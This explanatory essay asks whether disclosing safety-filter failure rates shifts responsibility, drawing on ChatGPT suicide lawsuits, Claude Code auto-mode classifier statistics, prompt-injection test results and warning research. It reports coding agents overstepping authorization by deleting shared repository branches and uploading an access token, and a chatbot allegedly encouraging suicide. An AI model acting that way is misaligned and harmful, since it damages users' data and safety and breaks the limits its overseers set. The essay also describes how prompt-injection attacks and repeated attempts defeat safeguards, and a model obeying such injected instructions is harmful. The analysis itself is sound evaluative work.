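# Does disclosing a safety filter's failure rate shift responsibility or excuse the company?

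## The question and the terms it needs

A safety filter is an automatic check meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful output or taking a harmful action. Some filters scan what a user types, some scan the system's answer before the user sees it, and some inspect a command before a software agent runs it. Every filter misses some of what it is meant to stop. Deployers, the companies that offer AI systems to users whether or not they built the underlying model, increasingly admit this in public, sometimes with figures. Such an admission can help users make decisions, as a drug label helps a patient, or it can mostly protect the company, as a car park's sign disclaiming liability for theft protects the owner. Users, lawyers and courts now disagree about which of these it does.

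### A death after an admission

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI admitted two weaknesses in the safeguards of its chatbot, ChatGPT. It wrote that they work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also reported that its classifiers, the programs that score text for harm, had let some content through, usually because they underestimated its severity.

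Less than ten weeks later, Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man from Colorado, died by suicide. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, she alleges that her son came to treat ChatGPT as a friend and then as a therapist, and that it finally encouraged him to die. OpenAI called the death "a very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the filings. It has denied liability in similar cases.

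Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide* reports that Gordon had heard about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are also suing OpenAI over his suicide, and worried that ChatGPT was manipulating him. It also reports that Gray wants the court to order prominent warnings about psychological risk and changes to the product, such as automatically ending a conversation when suicide comes up.

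The August post did not change the software, and neither news account mentions Gordon having read it. He did have a rough idea from the Raine case that something could go wrong, which is probably more than most users had. The post may well affect the lawsuit, since OpenAI's lawyers could cite it as public notice of the risk, and Gray's lawyers could cite the same sentences as proof that the company knew of the weakness and kept offering the product.

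### How a filter errs

Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations in a day, and 100 of them are harmful ones that the filter should block. The base rate, meaning how often harmful cases arise at all in ordinary use, is then 0.1 percent. The filter gives every conversation a danger score, and the company picks the threshold above which it blocks. Here are invented counts for one filter at two thresholds:

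| | High threshold (blocks less) | Low threshold (blocks more) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 90 | 98 |
| Harmful, let through | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless, blocked by mistake | 999 | 4,995 |
| Harmless, let through | 98,901 | 94,905 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 2% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the fraction of cases a filter should block but lets through. At the high threshold, it is 10 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless cases the filter blocks by mistake, which is 999 out of 99,900 at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold catches eight more harmful conversations and wrongly blocks 3,996 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each harmful one caught. Reducing misses increases false positives because the scores of harmful and harmless conversations overlap. For example, a novelist's draft can look like a crisis, and a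 real crisis can look like small talk.

The low base rate makes this worse. If $b$ is the base rate, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of blocked conversations that really are harmful is

$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

That comes to about 8 percent at the high threshold and about 2 percent at the low one, even though the filter catches nearly everything it should. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

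Mistaken blocks can also do damage. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code detected that files were vanishing and tried to stop the runaway process, but a safety classifier blocked the attempt twice. The blog is a thin source, but if its account is accurate, a false positive prolonged the kind of harm that safeguards exist to prevent.

The trade-off holds for a given filter, though, and a company can build a better one. A filter with better training data, or one that considers a whole conversation rather than just the latest message, can lower both error rates together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for spotting risk that emerges over time. It came less than nine months after the August admission. That doesn't prove OpenAI could have shipped the updates sooner, but it does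 suggest that the weakness could be reduced. No filter is perfect, whether its miss rate is 10 percent or 2 percent, but that rate depends partly on where the company sets the threshold and partly on how much effort it puts into the filter.

The residual failure rate, the share of harmful cases that get past every safeguard, also matters to the person affected. Most deployers use several safeguards, so a model trained to refuse may still stop a harmful case that the filter misses. If the filter misses ten of 100 harmful cases and the model refuses six of those ten, the residual failure rate is 4 percent. The filter's own miss rate is still 10 percent, and a company could truthfully publish either number.

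### Three meanings of responsibility

Asking who is responsible for a harm can mean asking who caused it, who is morally to blame for it, or who must pay for it or repair it. These questions often have different answers. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but deserves no blame. An employer may have to pay for an accident that an employee caused.

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case includes arguments about cause, fault and who bears the loss. On cause, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's filing that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The filing also cites risk factors that Raine had described as going back years before he used ChatGPT. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also argued "unauthorized use", which moves some of the fault to the user. On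 who bears the loss, OpenAI relied on a clause in its terms saying that people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk". A court could reject the argument about cause and still have to decide what effect the clause has.

A less painful example shows how a disclosure affects each. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's commands so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* quotes Anthropic's warning at launch that "the classifier may still allow some risky actions", for instance when the user's intent is ambiguous. A developer might read this warning, switch on auto mode in a folder holding the only copy of a client's records, and lose them when the agent deletes the folder.

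The warning does not change the cause, since the agent still issued the command and the filter still passed it. It does shift some of the blame to the developer, who knew of the risk and could have made a backup in a minute. Who pays is a separate question. The client read no warning and agreed to nothing, so the client can still seek compensation from the developer. Whether the developer can recover anything from Anthropic depends on their contract and the law.

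If the developer had never chosen auto mode and never seen the warning, very little blame would shift. This case is plausible, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that default for several of its subscription plans.

Disclosure can also increase the company's share of the blame without reducing the user's, because a company that has published a miss rate can hardly claim later that it didn't know its filter sometimes failed.

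### The legal vocabulary

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. It depends largely on what the defendant could foresee. When a woman sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it, OpenAI replied that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no legal duty to give any warning that might have stopped it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

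Strict liability drops the question of carelessness. The seller of a defective product pays for the injuries that the defect causes, even if the seller took every reasonable care. (Lawyers still dispute whether, and when, a chatbot counts as a product.)

Failure to warn is the claim that a product was defective because the maker did not adequately disclose its risks. Design defect is the claim that the maker should have made the product safer, whatever its label said. To support a design claim, plaintiffs commonly point to a reasonable alternative design, a safer version that the maker could feasibly have chosen. A good disclosure is a direct answer to a failure-to-warn claim but at best a partial answer to a design claim.

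Deception and unfairness are terms from consumer-protection law. A company deceives when it says or omits something in a way likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter that affects their choices. A correctly calculated failure rate can mislead consumers if the company measured it on cases unlike the ones they encounter. Under US federal law, a practice is unfair, even without a misleading statement, if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

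Four advocacy organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) concerns incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control. The plaintiffs want court orders, not damages.

Families tend to plead several of these claims together, whether the death came before or after OpenAI's admission. Amaurie Lacey died on June 2, 2025, twelve weeks before the August post. His father's suit, as the advocacy group Tech Justice Law summarizes it, combines strict liability, failure to warn, negligent design and unfair competition. Gray's suit, over a death after the post, includes product liability and failure to warn. So the admission has not led plaintiffs to drop the failure-to-warn claim, which it would seem to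 answer most directly. Many such suits are now coordinated in one California proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and three more that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October 2026 are likely to join it.

### Four kinds of statement

"Disclosure" covers statements that serve quite different purposes. The least informative is the generic disclaimer, a warning without numbers or details, such as the notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes". It is true of every system, whatever its failure rate, so nobody can use it to tell a careful deployer from a careless one.

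A clause in the terms of use is part of a contract, and its main purpose is to allocate losses. In October 2025 OpenAI reworded its terms so that users may not seek tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), thought the aim was to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, was unsure the wording would work as a defence: "who knows if this is going to be sufficient."

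Figures usually appear in technical documents, especially system cards, the safety documents developers publish with their models. The figures can be precise but of little use to an ordinary reader. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports scores on test conversations chosen to be difficult, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A user who read it would not learn how often the safeguards fail in conversations like their own.

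A warning at the moment of use reaches people while they can still act on it. Claude Code's manual permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a command before it runs, come close to this. Their weakness is that users get into the habit of approving them. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of the prompts, but some of those approvals must reflect that most commands are fine, so the figure alone doesn't measure inattention.

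OpenAI's August post fits none of these descriptions well. It is far more specific than a generic disclaimer because it names long conversations as the condition under which safeguards weaken. But it gives no failure rate, and it appeared on the company's website rather than in the chat window. Inside the chat, the measure OpenAI described for very long sessions was a nudge to take a break, which does not inform users that the safeguards may be weakening.

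### Two rival views

On one view, an informed adult who uses the system anyway takes on the risk. People knowingly run risks with cars, ladders and power tools, and treating them as adults means leaving them both the decision and a share of its consequences. The user also often knows things that the deployer can't, such as whether a backup exists. Leong made a similar point to Bloomberg Law, saying "There is some level of responsibility on people" to understand what the machine is not. Another argument is that if publishing honest figures gave a company no protection, its lawyers would have reason to advise against it, and its engineers would have reason to block thousands more harmless conversations to avoid a handful of lawsuits.

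The opposing view is that the party that set the failure rate cannot shift responsibility for it by disclosing it. The deployer chose the threshold, the filter's budget and the release date, and users can change none of these. In the invented example, ten harmful conversations a day still get past the filter after the company publishes the 10 percent miss rate. If the filter is meant to catch suicidal crises, those conversations involve people in crisis, who are badly placed to weigh a statistic. Others who get hurt, like the victims at Florida State, may never have used the product or had any chance to accept its risks. And if disclosure were enough to excuse the company, it would nearly always be a cheaper way to avoid responsibility than building a better filter.

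People who hold the informed-choice view and people who reject it can agree that a person who never saw a warning has chosen nothing, and that the developer without a backup bears part of the loss. They disagree about cases where the user knew something and the company could have done more. Gordon's case seems to be one of these. He was an adult in therapy who had heard about Raine and kept using ChatGPT. His mother's suit centers on GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had already replaced as the default. OpenAI still let users pick it, even after reporting that the newer GPT-5 gave substantially fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. By his mother's account, Gordon had been emotionally dependent on the chatbot since late 2024, well before there was any admission for him to read.

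## What published failure rates measure and what they leave out

Adults can knowingly accept a risk only if they know roughly how large it is. In March 2026, Anthropic published unusually specific figures for the filter in Claude Code's auto mode. These figures are a good test of how much a user can learn from a failure rate, because Anthropic gave rates for both kinds of error, the sample sizes and its view of who should rely on the filter.

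### The auto mode figures

The main failure rate in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is 17 percent, the share of 52 real dangerous actions that the filter let through. Claude attempted these actions while Anthropic's staff were using it. Anthropic calls them overeager, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. In past incidents that Anthropic logged, one agent deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The filter also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak sensitive data and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

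Anthropic called the 17 percent figure "the honest number". It could instead have emphasized the 5.7 percent figure, which is a third as high and comes from a sample nearly 20 times as large.

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who has been running Claude Code with every permission check off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads each command before approving it. It tells users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and to use judgment about which tasks they let the agent run alone. This advice is probably more useful to most people than the percentage, because a developer who can't interpret a miss rate still knows whether they read commands before approving them.

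The sample of 52 real overeager actions is small. The published 17 percent miss rate probably reflects nine misses, which would give a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit such a result, of about 9 to 30 percent. This interval is approximate because the 17 percent may not correspond to a whole number of misses. Anthropic reports that the filter's fast first stage alone missed 6.6 percent of these actions, but three misses out of 52 would be 5.8 percent and four would be 7.7 percent. Anthropic may have run the test several times and averaged the results.

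The same calculation gives about 4.4 to 7.3 percent for the synthetic leaks and 0.3 to 0.5 percent for the mistaken blocks. Anthropic knows how often its filter blocks harmless actions much more precisely than how often it misses dangerous ones. This is hard to avoid, since harmless actions are plentiful, while a real dangerous action enters the sample only if Claude attempts it in a real session and somebody captures and labels it. Anthropic would need about 600 such cases to estimate the 17 percent rate to within three percentage points. Synthetic cases are a quick way to get a large sample, but the narrow interval around 5.7 percent applies only to cases like the generated ones.

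The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that everyone overlooked. A larger sample collected the same way would exclude them too. A filter may well overlook the same actions, in which case the true miss rate is higher than 17 percent. The rate could also be lower for ordinary users, since their projects and habits differ from those of Anthropic's engineers.

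Some published figures are almost no help in judging a filter's accuracy. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions include a block, and calls this evidence that the filter is "doing real work". But a block can be correct or mistaken. At the March false-positive rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one mistaken block. So the Gusto figure would be unsurprising even if no agent there had ever attempted anything dangerous.

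### From a miss rate to one user's risk

A developer deciding whether to use auto mode mostly wants to know how likely it is that a dangerous action will get past the filter in their own work. That depends on the miss rate $m$ and on the base rate $b$, here the share of the agent's actions that are dangerous. Each action has a chance $bm$ of being both dangerous and missed. The chance of at least one miss over $N$ actions is

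$$1-(1-bm)^N$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the classifier checks. It excludes low-risk actions, such as reading a file, because Claude Code runs them without using the classifier.

Anthropic did not publish the base rate with its miss rates, so any value of $b$ is an assumption. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a developer's agent takes 5,000 checked actions. The agent then attempts about five dangerous actions, and the filter stops about four of them. With a 17 percent miss rate, the chance that at least one gets through is about 57 percent. Other assumptions give very different answers:

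| Assumed base rate | Miss rate 9% | Miss rate 17% | Miss rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 57% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The risk roughly doubles or triples across the columns, which span the whole confidence interval for the miss rate, and changes by a factor of five to ten with each step down the rows. So for this developer, the missing base rate matters more than the small sample behind the miss rate. Someone who knows only the 17 percent miss rate can't tell whether a failure over these 5,000 actions is likely or very unlikely.

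The formula assumes that dangerous actions occur independently, which they probably don't. An agent that has misread an instruction may attempt several risky commands in a row, and some projects offer far more opportunities for damage than others. Clustering doesn't change the average number of misses, but it means that fewer users experience any and some experience several. The formula also counts all misses equally, even though a team may be able to restore a deleted branch from a colleague's copy but cannot recall a leaked customer database.

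Anthropic can estimate the base rate far better than any user can. For its August 2026 announcement, it examined real sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded how severe each harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The share was 2.4 percent in auto mode.

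These figures describe harm in actual use, which makes them more relevant than any test set. However, they are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what share of all sessions its pipeline flags. If the pipeline flags one auto mode session in 100, then 2.4 percent means about one serious incident per 4,200 sessions, plus any the pipeline misses. If it flags one in 10,000, the figure is about one per 420,000. The comparison with manual approval is also weaker than it looks, because people who chose auto mode before it became the default may have been doing different work.

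### Zero successes in 720 attempts

The August announcement also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows it as though it came from the user. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of test attacks that work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused something irreversible, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested.

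Zero observed successes are compatible with a true rate above zero. If the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on the rates that fit the result reasonably well:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 720 attempts, the limit is about 0.4 percent. But ten attempts at the same scenario may well succeed or fail together. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 4 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, gives the example of an attacker who sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. The attacker would compromise about four agents at a success rate of 0.4 percent and about 40 at a rate of 4 percent.

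Another result in that system card is a reason to take the higher limit seriously. In one coding test with safeguards on, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 2.05 percent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but it broke only 18. Some scenarios were clearly much easier than others, and repeating a hard one 200 times adds little information about the rest.

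The zero is also weaker evidence about the filter than it seems. When Trajectory Labs ran the latest Claude models with permission checks off and no additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers the same three models. The models resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch. The attacks succeeded more often, 5.83 percent of the time, against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Anthropic paid for this comparison, though Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios hidden from it. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI has since updated that mode.

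In a separate and more direct test of the classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo retested it on both the shared attacks and others that Anthropic had never seen, and the combined miss rate fell from 12 percent to 7 percent.

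Combining the two sets probably makes the filter look slightly better than it is, since Anthropic had tuned it against the shared attacks. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12 percent of this set too, the new one missed about 8 percent (half of 12, plus 2 percent of the other 88). So most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic cautions against treating 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

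The failure rates of 17 percent in March and 12, 7 and zero percent in August come from different tests, so they don't show that the filter has nearly stopped failing. A study with paid testers used yet another test, in which auto mode missed 11 percent of planted dangerous commands. Anthropic's August announcement made auto mode the default on several plans but included no new figure for the 52 real overeager actions, so it doesn't show whether the 17 percent rate has fallen, or by how much.

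### Sensitive conversations and users' ages

For chatbots, the base rate is sometimes public. OpenAI estimated in its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that its updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's guidelines in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

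Multiplying 0.15 percent by the remaining 9 percent gives about one weekly user in 7,400, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how many people get a bad answer in a crisis. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the model presumably does better on typical ones, though the two figures don't show how much better. The 0.15 percent is also a share of people, while the 9 percent is a share of answers, and one person in crisis may receive dozens of answers in a week.

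Later OpenAI figures have the same limitation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with deliberately difficult simulated users that adapt to the model's replies over a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These tests do address the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI had admitted.

The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. A model that gives one dangerous answer in a conversation of 50 messages scores 98 percent for that conversation, even if that answer gets someone hurt. If 1 percent of messages violate policy and the violations are independent, about 40 percent of 50-message conversations would contain at least one. The share of conversations with any violation would be more useful to a worried parent than the share of messages.

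Published failure rates also depend on whether the test includes the safeguards that surround the model. OpenAI tested difficult real-world prompts without those safeguards, so its results don't measure how often failures remain once they are in place. Anthropic reports results with and without safeguards for some topics. With no added instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 95.69 percent of risky single requests about disordered eating. In Anthropic's chat app, which gives the model standing safety instructions, the figure was 99.43 percent. The failure rate was more than seven times as high without the instructions. A company that builds a diet app on the bare model can't assume that the lower rate applies to its product.

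Some of ChatGPT's protections depend on recognizing that a user is a minor. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as how long the account has existed, when it is used and the owner's stated age. If the evidence is unclear, ChatGPT applies the protections for teenagers. Adults misclassified as minors can regain full access by submitting a selfie to an identity-verification service.

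OpenAI's announcement includes no error rate. A parent would want to know what share of minors the system treats as adults, while an adult user might care more about the share of adults it treats as minors. Appeals give OpenAI some information about misclassified adults, who have a reason to complain. A 15-year-old with adult access has no such reason, so OpenAI could easily learn more about the adults its system inconveniences than about the minors it fails to protect.

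### How the developers' disclosures compare

A buyer choosing between AI agents would want failure rates from the same test, but developers' disclosures on prompt injection only partly provide them. The Google column below describes Gemini 3, which is older than the other two models, and is based on two press comparisons by VentureBeat. In the February 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Google claimed improvements over its previous models without giving absolute attack success rates. In the spring comparison, it also found no published injection rate for Gemini 3.

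| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of figure | Absolute attack success rates | A robustness score and an absolute rate from an outside test | Improvement relative to earlier models |
| Repeated attempts | Up to 200 per scenario | Up to 15 per scenario | No figures |
| Safeguards | Results with and without | On in the outside test | No comparison |

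Attackers can usually try again, so a failure rate for a single attempt understates their chance of eventually succeeding. VentureBeat cites a test of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which a single attack on an agent operating a computer's graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had got through in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

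OpenAI reports that in its internal tests, GPT-6 Astra's robustness to indirect prompt injection was 99.79 percent, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell eighteenfold, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, but the gain looks small when stated as robustness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives what appears to be the same 3.77 percent as an attack success rate, and cautions that it is not the probability of a breach in actual use.

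The closest thing to a common measure is a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 percent and OpenAI's Astra scored 8.5 percent, on attack sets of almost the same size (1,804 and 1,810 attacks). Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards specific to prompt injection and a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the difference in setup probably favored OpenAI if it favored either company. Anthropic also reports 9.2 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a buyer can find an absolute rate for a Google model in a competitor's system card.

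Even results under the same benchmark name can be hard to compare over time. The Decoder reported a 2.0 percent success rate after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's September card, the figure is 4.8 percent. The benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks in the meantime, so the rate most likely rose because the test became harder, not because the model became weaker.

The choice of test can matter more than the choice of developer. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 alone cover a wide range:

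| What the agent was doing | Attempts per scenario | Success rate, safeguards off | Success rate, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

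Anthropic could accurately have put either "0 percent" or "12.80 percent" in a headline, but neither is a good estimate of the risk an ordinary user faces. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained its attacker on the same scenarios it then tested on, an advantage that real attackers rarely have. For the browser test, Anthropic reused attacks that testers had developed against an older model, so a determined attacker who adapted to Fable 5.1 might sometimes succeed. The safeguards also differed, as the browser test used all of auto mode and the other tests used only a scanner for injected instructions.

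A failure rate can also describe a different system from the one in its label. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, Anthropic's classifiers sent 95 percent of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on a request that the older model handled. Anthropic's products redirect some requests in the same way, so including the older model makes the test more realistic, but the 9.26 percent rate is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself. Gray Swan also found that some results in earlier cards were mislabeled, because models described as running "without thinking" had been reasoning before they answered. Anthropic corrected this in the September card. By November it had released a successor, Fable 5.2, with its own system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

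A company that builds on someone else's model has to find the failure rate that matches its own setup. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's 0.5 percent attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser applied to Anthropic's own products with every safeguard on. Without safeguards, the rate was 31.5 percent. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface don't get those safeguards automatically, so a company that quotes the 0.5 percent to its customers may be describing protection that its product lacks.

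## What people do after reading a warning

A company can publish an accurate failure rate for the product people use without making them safer, because most users may never see the figure or may not change what they do. Psychologists and safety engineers have spent decades studying how people respond to warnings, mostly labels on machines, medicines and cigarettes. They have found that some warnings clearly change behavior and many have almost no effect.

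### From noticing to acting

The communication-human information processing model is a common way to analyze warnings. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes it as a path from a source, such as a manufacturer, through a channel, such as a label, to the person who receives the message. That person must pay attention to the warning, understand it, believe it and feel motivated enough to act. A later version adds memory, which matters when people read a warning long before they need it.

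People drop out at every step. In this invented example, each pass rate is the share of people who complete a step after completing the one before:

| Step | Pass rate | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 90% | 900 |
| Read it | 60% | 540 |
| Understand it | 80% | 432 |
| Believe it | 85% | 367 |
| Remember it when it matters | 75% | 275 |
| Act on it | 70% | 193 |

Only 19 percent of users act on the warning, although none of the six steps loses more than 40 percent of the people who reach it. Even if 90 percent of people passed each step, only $0.9^6$, or about 53 percent, would act on the warning. Getting everyone through a step with pass rate $p$ multiplies the final share by $1/p$, so the step with the lowest pass rate offers the most room for improvement. Getting every user to notice this warning would raise the final share from 19 to only 21 percent, while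 getting everyone who notices it to read it would raise the share to 32 percent.

Most people who notice a warning may still not follow it. *Safety Signs & Labels* (Young, Frantz and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 84 people to set up an office, on the pretext of studying how people arrange furniture. The participants had to remove a warning label to open the drawers of a file cabinet. Almost all of them (98 percent) noticed the label, 57 percent read at least part of it, and 17 percent (14 people) followed its instruction to load the bottom drawer first. Ten of those 14 hadn't read any of the label, so reading it can have influenced at most four people, even though courts often presume that people read an adequate warning. An earlier study with a different label and task found compliance of up to 53 percent.

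The ten people who acted safely without reading the label are a reason to distrust compliance rates measured without a comparison group. Stated intentions are even less reliable. In another study, 37 people mixed powders and liquids they believed were hazardous chemicals, beneath a sign about gloves and goggles. None of them looked at the sign before they started mixing. Afterwards, they rated their likelihood of wearing the equipment at 88 out of 100 for a sign with a colored warning panel and 69 for plain text. A company that surveyed its users about a new disclaimer could easily get similarly flattering answers.

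### What the meta-analyses found

Andrews (2011), in *Warnings and Disclosures*, summarizes two of the older meta-analyses on product warnings. Cox and colleagues (1997) combined 15 studies with 79 experimental conditions and found that warnings increased safe behavior among both students and non-students. Compliance varied a great deal, and in a few studies the warning had the opposite effect. Argo and Main (2004) combined more than 44 studies to find out what makes warnings stronger. Warnings got more attention when they were vivid or on the product itself, and less from people who knew the product well. None of the factors they examined affected comprehension.

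Andrews gives no effect sizes for either analysis. A larger analysis, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), pools 243 effect sizes from 66 articles and expresses them as correlations. The correlation with behavior was 0.39 for labels about using a product safely and 0.18 for labels that urge people to cut down or stop. If half of the people in a study see a label and half of all participants behave safely, a correlation of 0.39 means that about 70 percent of the warned group and 30 percent of the others behave safely. A correlation of 0.18 means about 59 and 41 percent.

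These effects are probably larger than they would be in everyday life, because participants in an experiment have fewer distractions and researchers often don't publish null results. The gap between the two kinds of label is still informative. Advice about safe use, such as backing up a folder before running a coding agent, is likely to have more effect than advice to cut down, which is mostly what someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot would get.

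Research on cigarette packs gives more detail about which steps change. Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, combined 37 experiments with 33,613 participants, all of which compared warnings that had pictures with warnings that had only text. They measured effects as $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. With a $d$ of 0.54, the average person who sees a picture scores higher than about 70 percent of those who see text. The table sets some of their results beside the 2017 correlations, which use a different scale:

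| Outcome | Cigarettes, pictures against text ($d$) | Safe-use labels ($r$) | Labels to cut down or stop ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | – | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | −0.03 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judgment (for cigarettes, perceived likelihood of harm) | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Intention to quit | 0.54 | – | – |
| Behavior | – | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Pictures on cigarette warnings attracted attention and made smokers more inclined to quit, but they didn't help people remember the text or make them think disease was more likely. The pictures also made people angrier at the warning ($d$ = 0.50). Only one of the 37 experiments measured behavior, and none put the warnings on smokers' own packs.

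*Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals But Not Risk Beliefs* (Noar, Rohde and colleagues, 2020), an update covering 57 samples, found the same pattern. Picture warnings increased fear and other negative emotions ($d$ = 0.60) and thinking about the risks ($d$ = 1.27), but hardly changed the perceived likelihood of harm ($d$ = 0.03). The update also cites a trial that measured behavior, in which Brewer and colleagues put picture or text warnings on the packs of 2,149 smokers for four weeks. Smokers with picture warnings reported more attempts to quit than those with text warnings.

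A warning can protect people without teaching them anything new about the size of the risk, perhaps because it upsets them or keeps reminding them of what they already know. That is good for public health, but it complicates the view that an adult who carries on after a warning has accepted a known risk. The number of smokers who quit because a picture scared them doesn't measure how well the remaining smokers understand their odds.

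### The case against relying on disclosure

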